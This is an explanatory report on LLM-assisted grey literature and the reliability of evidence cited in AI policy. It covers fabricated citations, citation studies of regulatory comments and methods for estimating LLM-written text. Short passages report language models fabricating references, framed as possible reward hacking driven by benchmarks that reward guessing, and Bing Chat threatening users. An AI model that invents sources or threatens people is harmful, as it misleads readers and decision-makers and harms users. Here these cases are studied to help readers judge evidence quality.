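# LLM-assisted grey literature and the quality of evidence behind AI policy claims

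## What is grey literature, and what can go wrong when an LLM helps to write it?

Grey literature is material that organisations and researchers publish themselves rather than through a commercial or journal publisher, such as government papers, think-tank and consultancy reports, working papers and preprints. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) policy relies on grey literature, partly because AI changes faster than journals can publish. Since late 2022, many writers of grey literature have used large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write and edit prose on request.

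LLM-assisted text is any text that an LLM drafted, rewrote or polished, even if it only corrected a comma. LLM-generated text is text that an LLM wrote wholly or almost wholly. Neither term implies anything about accuracy. Complaints about AI-written reports often conflate three things, each of which can be true without the others: that someone used an LLM to write the text, that the text cites a source that does not exist, and that a claim in it is false.

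### From white papers to tweets

The standard definition of grey literature, from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg, covers whatever government, academia, business and industry produce, on paper or electronically, that is "not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added "where publishing is not the primary activity of the producing body". Both versions classify a document by how it is published, regardless of its quality, so a ministry's white paper is grey literature no matter how many officials have checked it.

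Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, thought the older definition was too loose for the internet age because most of the web would qualify. The Prague definition, first presented in 2010, adds two main conditions: intellectual property rights must protect the document, and it must be "of sufficient quality to be collected and preserved" by a library or repository. These conditions help librarians decide what to keep, but a document that meets them can still contain false claims. The older, wider definition is more useful for AI policy because people cite blog posts whether or not a library would store them.

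Within that wide sense some sorting helps. Pizard, Porro and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices*, include a three-tier scheme in a checklist for officials who rely on grey literature:

| Tier | Control over the outlet, and credibility | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High | Books, magazines, theses, government reports, white papers | 1 |
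| Second | Moderate | Annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, question-and-answer sites, wiki articles | 0.5 |
| Third | Low | Blogs, emails, tweets | 0 |

The tiers come from management research via *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017). They are based on two continuous scales. "Expertise" is how far a reader can establish the producer's authority and knowledge, and "outlet control" is how far someone produces, moderates or edits the content using explicit, open criteria. Garousi and colleagues warn that a document's content can move it to another tier.

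The scheme does not fit AI policy well. Preprints, which Garousi and colleagues list elsewhere as grey literature, appear in none of the tiers. "White paper" covers both a government's considered statement and a software vendor's sales document, and both score 1. Other questions on the checklist would reveal that difference, such as whether the authors have a personal interest in the conclusion. But only three people tried the whole list, and two of them told Pizard and colleagues they would not use it again because it took too long.

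### Who checks what

In peer review, an editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow and whether the work is new. They usually see the manuscript but not the raw data, and they do not reliably look up the references. Reviewers at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, know better than most what an LLM can do, but *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers accepted there in 2025.

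Preprint servers check papers less thoroughly than peer-reviewed venues do, and they tell their users so. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they screen for things like plagiarism and offensive content and usually post a paper within days. On arXiv, the main server for computer science, moderators make "quick checks" of subject area and scholarly interest, according to its page *Volunteer Moderators*; if a submission looks acceptable, the moderator takes no action and it is posted. The social-science server SocArXiv states in its *Moderation Policy* that its moderators "do not thoroughly evaluate papers". Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually reached a peer-reviewed venue. But anyone who cites a preprint in a policy brief within a month of its posting has not waited for peer review.

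Reports from ministries, think tanks and consultancies go through internal sign-off. Schöpfel reports the objection that outsiders underrate this process, since agency reports often go through several levels of review before release. In his own surveys in France and Belgium, up to 60% of grey items had some quality control. Sign-off can be stricter than journal review at its best, for example in a statistical office. Its weakness is that the reviewers usually work for the same organisation as the author and also check for other things, such as whether the document fits the organisation's position or exposes it to a lawsuit.

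None of these procedures normally requires anyone to check every citation against the cited work or to collect the data again. A claim is unverified if nobody independent of its author has checked the evidence for it, though it may well be true.

### How a model writes a reference

An LLM writes one piece of text at a time, each a word or part of a word. Its developers train it to predict the next piece across a training corpus, the body of text from which it learns. When it writes, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look references up as part of this process. References are also easy to imitate because they follow a standard pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. For a famous paper, the likeliest continuation is the correct reference, because the corpus contains it many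 times. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references without letting it search. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. The model reproduced references to papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations almost word for word. In another case, the model invented an article on a marketing technique by combining real researchers' surnames, the first half of a real title and the name of a real journal.

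*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical and an institutional reason why models guess instead of answering "I don't know". Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers then tune the model further, and most of the tests they use to guide this work give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Tuning also seems to make fabricated references more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models and found fabrication in 4.8% of cases before such tuning and 56.7% after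 it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in tuned models but not in untuned ones. Whether reward in training causes this is unproven, and Naboulsi allows that the tuned models may simply be following the instruction to cite.

### Four faults in one sentence

Policy briefs often contain sentences like this made-up one: "A 2025 study found that 40% of firms now use AI." Such a sentence can be wrong in four ways, and each takes a different check to find.

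A cited study may not exist. This report calls such a citation a fabricated reference, whether a person or a machine invented it, though many authors call it a hallucinated citation. Searching for the title will usually show that the work does not exist.

An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not support the writer's claim. For example, a report might say that 40% of firms use AI and cite a study that found 40% had *considered* using it. A title search will not catch this error because the study exists, so someone has to read it.

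The study may also exist and report exactly 40%, but on data too weak to support the figure. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer questionnaires. Its authors acknowledge that such people may be more enthusiastic about technology than their colleagues, and so more likely to use AI. They found that 93% of respondents in technology and digital services used AI, against 53% in social welfare and housing. The gap between professions may be real despite this bias, but the percentages themselves are harder to trust. A brief that quotes one of them on its own leaves out the authors' warning about the sample.

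The last fault, and the hardest to see, is citing a correct number that measures something other than what the argument needs. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services" (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*). In the second October survey, 10% of respondents had (*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). The bureau then widened the question to "any business function", which includes tasks like drafting emails, and from December to May the share was between 17% and 20% (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Because the two questions cover different uses of AI, the rise from 10% to about 18% doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled over the winter.

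The choice of what to count affects the estimate even more than the wording does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, but finds that about 41% of individuals use generative AI for work. TechInformed reports a third estimate, that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. All three can be true, since large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. A writer who wants a figure of about 40% can take it from the survey of individuals, and if the brief then applies that figure to firms, the citation also fails to support the claim.

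All of these problems existed before LLMs. Elsevier, the journal publisher, once made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference. By 2017 it had almost 400 citations, Retraction Watch (2017) reported in *The “phantom reference”*. Citations of real work that doesn't support the claim are far more common. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that had checked some 32,000 quotations and references in medical papers. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong, and found no improvement over a decade. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is rough, but the literature search ended in October 2023, before LLMs could account for much of it. Weak data and mismatched measures, such as a self-selected panel and a reworded question, come from the design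 of a survey and would be there even if no LLM had helped to write the report.

This history complicates measurement. A citation audit, which systematically checks whether the references in a set of documents exist or support the text, will flag something in documents of any age. Some of the flagged references are false positives, meaning they are sound and were flagged by mistake. (Tools that look for LLM-written text also produce false positives when they flag a human's prose.) Auditors therefore need a baseline rate, which is how often the same measure flags documents from before LLMs were widely used. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts only the excess over that baseline as hallucinated.

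LLM help also doesn't always introduce errors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance. Yet *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that an estimated 0.27% of references in 2025 were hallucinated in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. The first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of references, but even if every hallucinated reference were in a different paper, only a small minority of papers would contain one.

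An LLM that only tidies sentences and leaves the references alone won't introduce a false one, but asking it to supply a source is much riskier. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, the newest from May 2026, to fill in a missing reference without web search. The share of answers that matched no real work ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to give a reference about half the time, to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B.

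Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents as it answers, does not remove the risk of fake references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems with web search, from a generation that newer models have since replaced. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, though a few of these may be real pages that the archive missed. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared several model families with search switched off and found that the 2026 versions cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and produced more fake references per answer. The paper conjectures that the newer models learned to cite with a search tool and keep citing without one.

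### Why people rely on it anyway

Speed is the oldest argument for grey literature. Schöpfel recounts that Charles Auger, who wrote a standard work on reports in 1975, considered them faster and more flexible than other channels, with room for considerable detail. Preprints are also free to read, and researchers can use them to publish null results, which journals tend to reject.

The stronger argument is that some knowledge hardly appears in journals. Pizard and colleagues screened 984 papers from 2024 for evidence on how governments build and run software and found it in four. In the same year, Uruguay's digital government agency alone published 112 documents. Garousi and colleagues cite a medical study that searched health ministry and drug-control agency websites and prison literature databases, and drew 75% to 85% of its results from grey sources. They also concede that grey documents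 often describe their methods poorly.

The American adoption figures show why grey literature is useful. They come from a statistical office and from economists at central banks, and no journal could publish a new count of firms twice a month. The Census Bureau also published the change in its question, so readers can tell that the jump from 10% to 18% was not all growth.

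## What do people cite when they argue about AI policy?

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite public comments. Most agencies post the comments online, so researchers can count what people cite when they try to persuade a regulator. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did this for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Most citations in the comments they studied were to sources other than research, and 41.9% of the citations to research were to preprints.

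### Counting citations in 2,664 comments

They searched the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its official notices, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had to concern AI directly and have led to a government response, such as a guidance document. The search yielded 13,698 comments.

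Most of these comments never entered the analysis. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that short comments rarely have much substance. At least 8,327 of those came from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, extra attachments and near-identical letters from organised campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. The paper's regression table places all of them in 26 dockets, so the other 14 dockets seem to have contributed none. The results therefore describe organisations and unusually thorough individuals better than they describe the general public.

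Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google LLM that newer models have since replaced, extracted the citations from each comment, along with the sentence each one supported. It had separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand, counting near matches as matches. About four-fifths of the citation text it extracted matched something a person had marked, and it found between 81% and 90% of what people had marked. It found links and footnotes at similar rates (82% of links and 81% of footnotes and references). A large difference would have distorted comparisons between groups, since lawyers tend to use footnotes and bloggers tend to use links.

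Tran and colleagues then used simple rules to sort most citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, for example by looking for ".gov" in an address. For 2,714 citations that the rules could not place, Claude Opus 5 searched the web and proposed a category. They accepted its answer only where it reported high confidence, which was about half the time. They checked 623 of the accepted answers and found three wrong. The paper is itself an LLM-assisted preprint, and it shows how much checking such work can include. A few of its numbers differ between the text and a chart.

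### Mostly websites

The comments contained 26,540 citations. More than half (14,403) were to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government documents and 1,678 to legal sources. About a quarter of the website citations were to news articles. Another 9,716 website citations were in a leftover group that can include anything from a technical report to a company's blog post. Much of the grey literature that think tanks and companies publish is probably in this group, which nobody has sorted.

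Tran and colleagues recorded whether each research article had passed peer review by the day it was cited. Of 4,451 research citations, 1,867 were to preprints and 2,584 to peer-reviewed work. Peer-reviewed papers account for only about 10% of everything cited in the comments, or 13% if every research citation missing from this comparison was to a peer-reviewed paper. The total includes sources such as statutes, which nobody expects to be peer reviewed, so the low share is less alarming than it sounds, but a regulator would still usually be wrong to assume that a footnote in a comment leads to a peer-reviewed paper.

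Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues compare this with an estimate of up to 66% for computer science preprints. They think the gap is probably because people tend to cite recent work, which has had less time to get through peer review. They treat peer review only as a measure of how early a finding reaches regulators, not of its quality. Their 41.9% is close to the 40% that Suh and Byrne found in AI policy documents for 2024.

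Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited less than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. The table shows each group's citations as a multiple of the business figure, with comment length held constant.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
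|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

These ratios follow from the paper's regression tables. Its chart gives slightly different values, such as 8.16 instead of 7.84 for university citations of research. The differences between universities and businesses on government documents and law, and between trade associations and businesses on research, are too uncertain to mean much.

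Tran and colleagues conclude that universities and government bodies each cite the kind of evidence they produce. This fits universities but fits government bodies poorly, because they cited research at 5.6 times the business rate and government documents at only 3.3 times. There were few government commenters, so neither figure is precise. Tran and colleagues are more convincing when they suggest that firms cite informal sources in their comments, while the trade associations that represent them argue from law and official documents.

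Preprints made up 26.4% of the research that trade associations cited and 51.0% of what civil society organisations cited, but no group clearly differed from another once the researchers allowed for repeat commenters and for length.

### Citing oneself

Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter cited its own website or a paper with an author from its own organisation. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once. Businesses did not stand out, although the researchers had expected them to cite themselves more than others do, because an earlier study of comments on public health had found that pattern. Just 38 commenters produced 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups.

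When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. If a company cites its own preprint to a regulator, quite possibly nobody outside the company has checked the work. But this was an exploratory result from a small number of citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to study further. They also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their counts contradict this. Only 15.6% of the research papers that businesses cited were their own, against 40.3% for universities. This comparison may somewhat understate how often businesses cite their own work, since records of authorship are patchier for web pages than for papers.

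The larger worry behind the study is "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in the comments, since businesses cited less than most others. This is good evidence against one version of the worry, but it doesn't settle whether industry shapes the evidence earlier on. If a university cites a preprint by Google researchers, the study counts it as a university citing research, and Google does not appear in the result.

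The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguished "honest brokers", experts who widen a decision-maker's options, from "issue advocates", who narrow them. Tran and colleagues classify civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. The data don't establish this, because a campaign group can cite research, statutes and news articles that all support the same position, and the study did not look at what any citation was for. It also did not test whether the cited works support the claims, or report how many of those works do not exist.

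It's also unclear how much citations matter to the outcome. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

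### What governments and think tanks cite

Overton, a searchable index of policy documents, is the main source for what governments and others publish themselves, as opposed to the comments that people send to governments. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined all 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025, on every subject. Only 7.7% cited any scholarly work. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, and 4.7% for governments. Think tanks were also much more likely than governments to cite other policy documents (38.0% against 7.4%).

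All of these numbers are probably too low. Overton's software searches for text that resembles references and matches it against Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers. It misses works without an identifier and handles Western reference styles better than Chinese or Japanese ones. Officials may also read research without citing it. The average also depends heavily on which documents Overton collects. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) used a June 2020 version with 2.73 million documents, about 14.5% of which cited research. The later figure is roughly half that, but Murat and colleagues caution that the drop may partly reflect the many government documents Overton has added since, rather than a turn away from science.

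Fang and colleagues also found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. It was also much higher for older work, at 6.5% for papers from 2010 and 0.8% for papers from 2019. These data end before ChatGPT, so they cannot describe today's AI policy, and they leave out preprints. But the delay of years before policy documents cite a paper helps to explain why people cite preprints when they argue about AI, where systems change within months.

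Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between those documents and research articles. Much of the influence they traced was indirect, with intergovernmental organisations as the main intermediaries. A national ministry might, for instance, cite an intergovernmental report that cites a study. American research supported policymaking in the US and abroad, while research from EU countries mainly served the EU and intergovernmental bodies. Indirect citation saves officials a lot of reading, and a good summary by specialists may well be more reliable than an official's own reading of a technical paper. But officials then rely on someone else's reading of the study, so an unsupported citation in the intermediate report can pass into the ministry's document.

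Which studies get cited also depends on who wrote them and, in the US, on the party of whoever is citing them. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) tracked 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023, and attributes much of a paper's chance of being cited to whether policy documents had cited its authors before. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined US congressional reports, hearings and think-tank publications, and found few papers that both Republican and Democratic documents cited. An earlier study by Furnas and others put the overlap at 5% of cited papers. So two reports on the same question can each have a long, accurate reference list and share almost no sources.

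### How much evidence should policy wait for?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models, largely out of concern about possible future disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The news site Transformer noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the fight over the bill, many of them from people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks.

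The best-known academic version is more moderate. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", mainly because a law written without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. As an example of weak foundations, they cite EU and US rules that applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and say no solid evidence supports the thresholds chosen. They want research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools like search engines. They also want more transparency from developers, early-warning systems, and a blueprint that sets out in advance which policy should follow if a particular capability or harm appears. The blueprint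 is a good idea because people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from being gathered. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A policy that follows the existing evidence will also neglect harms that are harder to measure. Past success can be misleading too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers discounted the warnings.

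Casper and colleagues also compare the AI debate with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies spent decades asking for more research before anyone regulated them. They set quotations from those debates next to similar ones about AI. They also point out that the 2024 statement did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies, including Meta. It should have disclosed those ties, but neither point shows that the statement is wrong. Asking for more evidence is often reasonable, even though tobacco companies misused the request, and the similarity of the quotations doesn't show whether it is reasonable in the case of AI.

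The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a certain use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or pay for an outside risk assessment. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules and consider the burden small, mostly extra paperwork. They note that large developers have already promised to do some of these things voluntarily, though that is weaker evidence of a small burden for smaller developers.

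Put this way, the two sides are fairly close. The 2024 statement reserved its high standard for "highly committal" policy, and a duty to report incidents is hardly that. Its authors wanted to study how much developers should disclose, while Casper and colleagues wanted to require disclosure at once. By July 2025 all seventeen of the statement's authors had joined a call for governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and they now warned that others had used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction. The remaining dispute is over how to deal with an unprecedented catastrophe, where the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. An early-warning system would help only if there were warning signs beforehand and somebody were obliged to act on them.

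Neither side says much about how to tell good evidence from bad. The 2024 statement never defines its "high evidentiary standard", so a hostile reader can always set it above whatever evidence exists. The process rules would create a lot of new grey literature, mostly by companies describing their own products. Casper and colleagues try to address this by asking for independent assessments, whistleblower protection and publication of the documents with redactions. Tran and colleagues see a contradiction between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses cite in their own comments, but they did not show that the businesses making those calls are the ones that cite the least.

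### How the International AI Safety Report chooses its sources

Health policy has a formal system, GRADE, for scoring evidence. AI policy has nothing so settled. The closest thing to a shared reference is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. According to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to it. An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, but the experts had full control over the content.

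The 2025 edition did not require its sources to be peer reviewed. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the expert authors used their own judgement to choose high-quality sources, based on three criteria: originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. Requiring peer review would have excluded much of the recent research, so this is a sensible choice for such a young field. But it makes the authors, rather than journals, responsible for judging quality, and readers have to trust that they applied the criteria well.

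The criteria also determine only which sources qualify and, unlike a scale such as GRADE, don't show readers which sources are stronger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which inspired the AI report, ties its wording to fixed ranges of probability so readers know how likely its authors think a finding is. It reaches those judgements through repeated meetings and several rounds of outside review. Bommasani considers the AI report the best summary of evidence available, but says it is meant to gather evidence and AI policy still has no established way for scientists to reach a consensus. He proposes building one at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, though he concedes that the conference's dependence on industry money could be a problem.

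Of the three criteria, openness about methods is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it only requires seeing whether a document describes its methods and limitations. Impact is the riskiest, since a figure can have a large impact just because many people have repeated it.

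## How is LLM-written text measured, and how much of the research literature contains it?

Very few authors say that an LLM helped them write. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found such a statement in only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025. Researchers therefore have to infer how common the practice is from the text. Some count words that LLMs overuse. Others treat a large body of papers as a mixture of human and LLM writing, or run a classifier on each document. Their estimates for research papers range from about 12% to almost 90%, largely because they counted different things.

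### Excess words

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal" spread quickly through scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It compared how often words appeared with how often they were expected to appear based on earlier years, much as statisticians compared actual and expected deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

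For each word, they calculated *p*, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it at least once. They then drew a straight line through the word's frequencies in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. This gave them *q*, the share they would have expected without LLMs. The excess is the difference between the two:

δ = *p* − *q*

If a word appeared in 10.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.2% in 2022, extending that trend in a straight line predicts 10.6% for 2024. If 15.8% of abstracts actually contain the word that year, the gap is 5.2 percentage points. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of that size for the word "potential" and concluded that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through an LLM.

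The gap *p* − *q* is a minimum for β, the share of abstracts that went through an LLM. Let *m* be the frequency of the word in those abstracts. The other abstracts still contain the word at the rate *q*, so *p* = (1 − β)*q* + β*m*, and therefore *p* − *q* = β(*m* − *q*). Since *m* − *q* can't be more than 1, β must be at least *p* − *q*. β is usually much larger, because an LLM can rewrite an abstract without using that word.

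To raise their minimum estimate, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "within". They averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

New research topics also change vocabulary, but they affect different words. During the pandemic, nearly all the excess words were content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Between 2013 and 2019, no word of either kind had a gap of more than one percentage point.

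The minimum was about 5% for papers from the UK and Australia and about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined and 25% for *Sensors*, a less selective journal. These gaps may exaggerate the real differences in use. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers might use LLMs just as often but be quicker to delete words that sound unnatural.

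Two members of the team later turned the minimum into an estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, started from the fact that *m*, being a share of abstracts, can't exceed 1. It follows that:

β ≥ (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Holzwarth and colleagues found "these" in 50% of the abstracts they studied from December 2025, against an expected 33%. Since 33% of the abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, an LLM could only have added it to the other 67%. Dividing the 17-point gap by 67 gives a minimum of 25% for the share of abstracts with LLM-written text. They then chose sets of marker words so large that almost every recent paper contained at least one of them, which brings the minimum close to the true value.

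They applied this to 1.2 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. They estimated that 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers from 2024 showed signs of LLM help. For full papers, the estimate rose to 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

These estimates depend heavily on the forecast of how people would have written without LLMs. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries, they used a word set that 83% of papers already contained in 2022 and 95% contained in 2025. If the forecast for 2025 is 84%, the formula gives 11/16, or 69%, but if the forecast is 88%, it gives 7/12, or 58%. They tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation used the correct human frequencies, so it could not test the forecast.

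Saad and Ting found a case where the method fails. They applied it to full astronomy papers, first with marker words and then with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", that LLMs should not overuse. The marker words gave an estimate of 47% for 2025. The neutral words, which should have given zero, gave 51%. Saad and Ting attribute the error to longer papers. The typical length rose from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

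Biomedical papers may have the same problem, in which case 89% is too high. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated their analysis on random 255-word passages, which removes the effect of length. In December 2025, they found signs of LLM help in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of passages from methods sections. Signs in any section count for the whole paper, so about two-thirds is a reasonable minimum for the share of papers with LLM help that month, provided the forecast of human vocabulary is sound.

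Saad and Ting's own method measures how often marker words occur per word of text. They used 392 papers whose authors disclosed LLM help to estimate the typical rate in such papers. They estimate that LLM-assisted text appears in 20% of astronomy papers from 2024, 54% (± 8 percentage points) from 2025, and 87% from the first half of 2026.

### Mixtures of human and LLM writing

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, began with samples of both kinds of writing. They took one set of word frequencies, *P*, from papers published before ChatGPT, and another, *Q*, from text that they had an LLM produce. If LLMs substantially altered a share α of the sentences in a body of papers, the word frequencies in the whole body should be:

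(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

The researchers then look for the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable. For example, a single word might appear in 1% of human sentences and 9% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a collection, the estimate of α from that word is 25%, because 3% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 9%. The real method does this for a large vocabulary at once.

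This method works for a collection of papers but not for a single paper, which contains too few of these words. A ten-sentence abstract written entirely by an LLM would still have a 39% chance of not containing the imaginary word, while about 10% of human abstracts would contain it. Over 30,000 sentences, these chance differences largely cancel out, and even this one word would usually be enough to estimate α to within two or three percentage points.

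Liang and colleagues checked their method on papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, by mixing in known amounts of LLM text. Its estimates were off by at most 3.5 percentage points. They then applied it to 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology preprint server) and 15 journals in the *Nature* group, published between January 2020 and September 2024.

| Field or journals | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 | Baseline, November 2022 |
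|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| *Nature* group | 8.9% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The last column is the baseline rate. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the last day of the month that column covers, so the sentences counted there are almost certainly false positives. For introductions to mathematics papers, the rise above the baseline is smaller than the method's possible error, so the data barely show any LLM use there. The rise in computer science is far too large for that error to explain. It also matters most for AI policy, because many of the preprints that people cite to regulators are about computer science.

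Computer scientists who had posted three or more preprints as first author in 2023 had slightly more LLM-altered text in their abstracts than those who had posted fewer (22.9% against 20.0%). Abstracts that closely resembled another paper's also had more than distinctive ones (23.0% against 18.7%). Liang and colleagues suggest that competition in crowded fields may push people to write faster, but LLM editing could also make abstracts more alike.

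These percentages are shares of sentences. If LLMs altered 22.5% of sentences, between a fifth and a quarter of authors could have had an LLM rewrite their whole abstract, or nearly all authors could have had it rewrite two or three sentences. The share of papers with some LLM text is therefore probably higher than 22.5%, perhaps much higher. Liang and colleagues also meant "altered" to exclude corrections of spelling and grammar.

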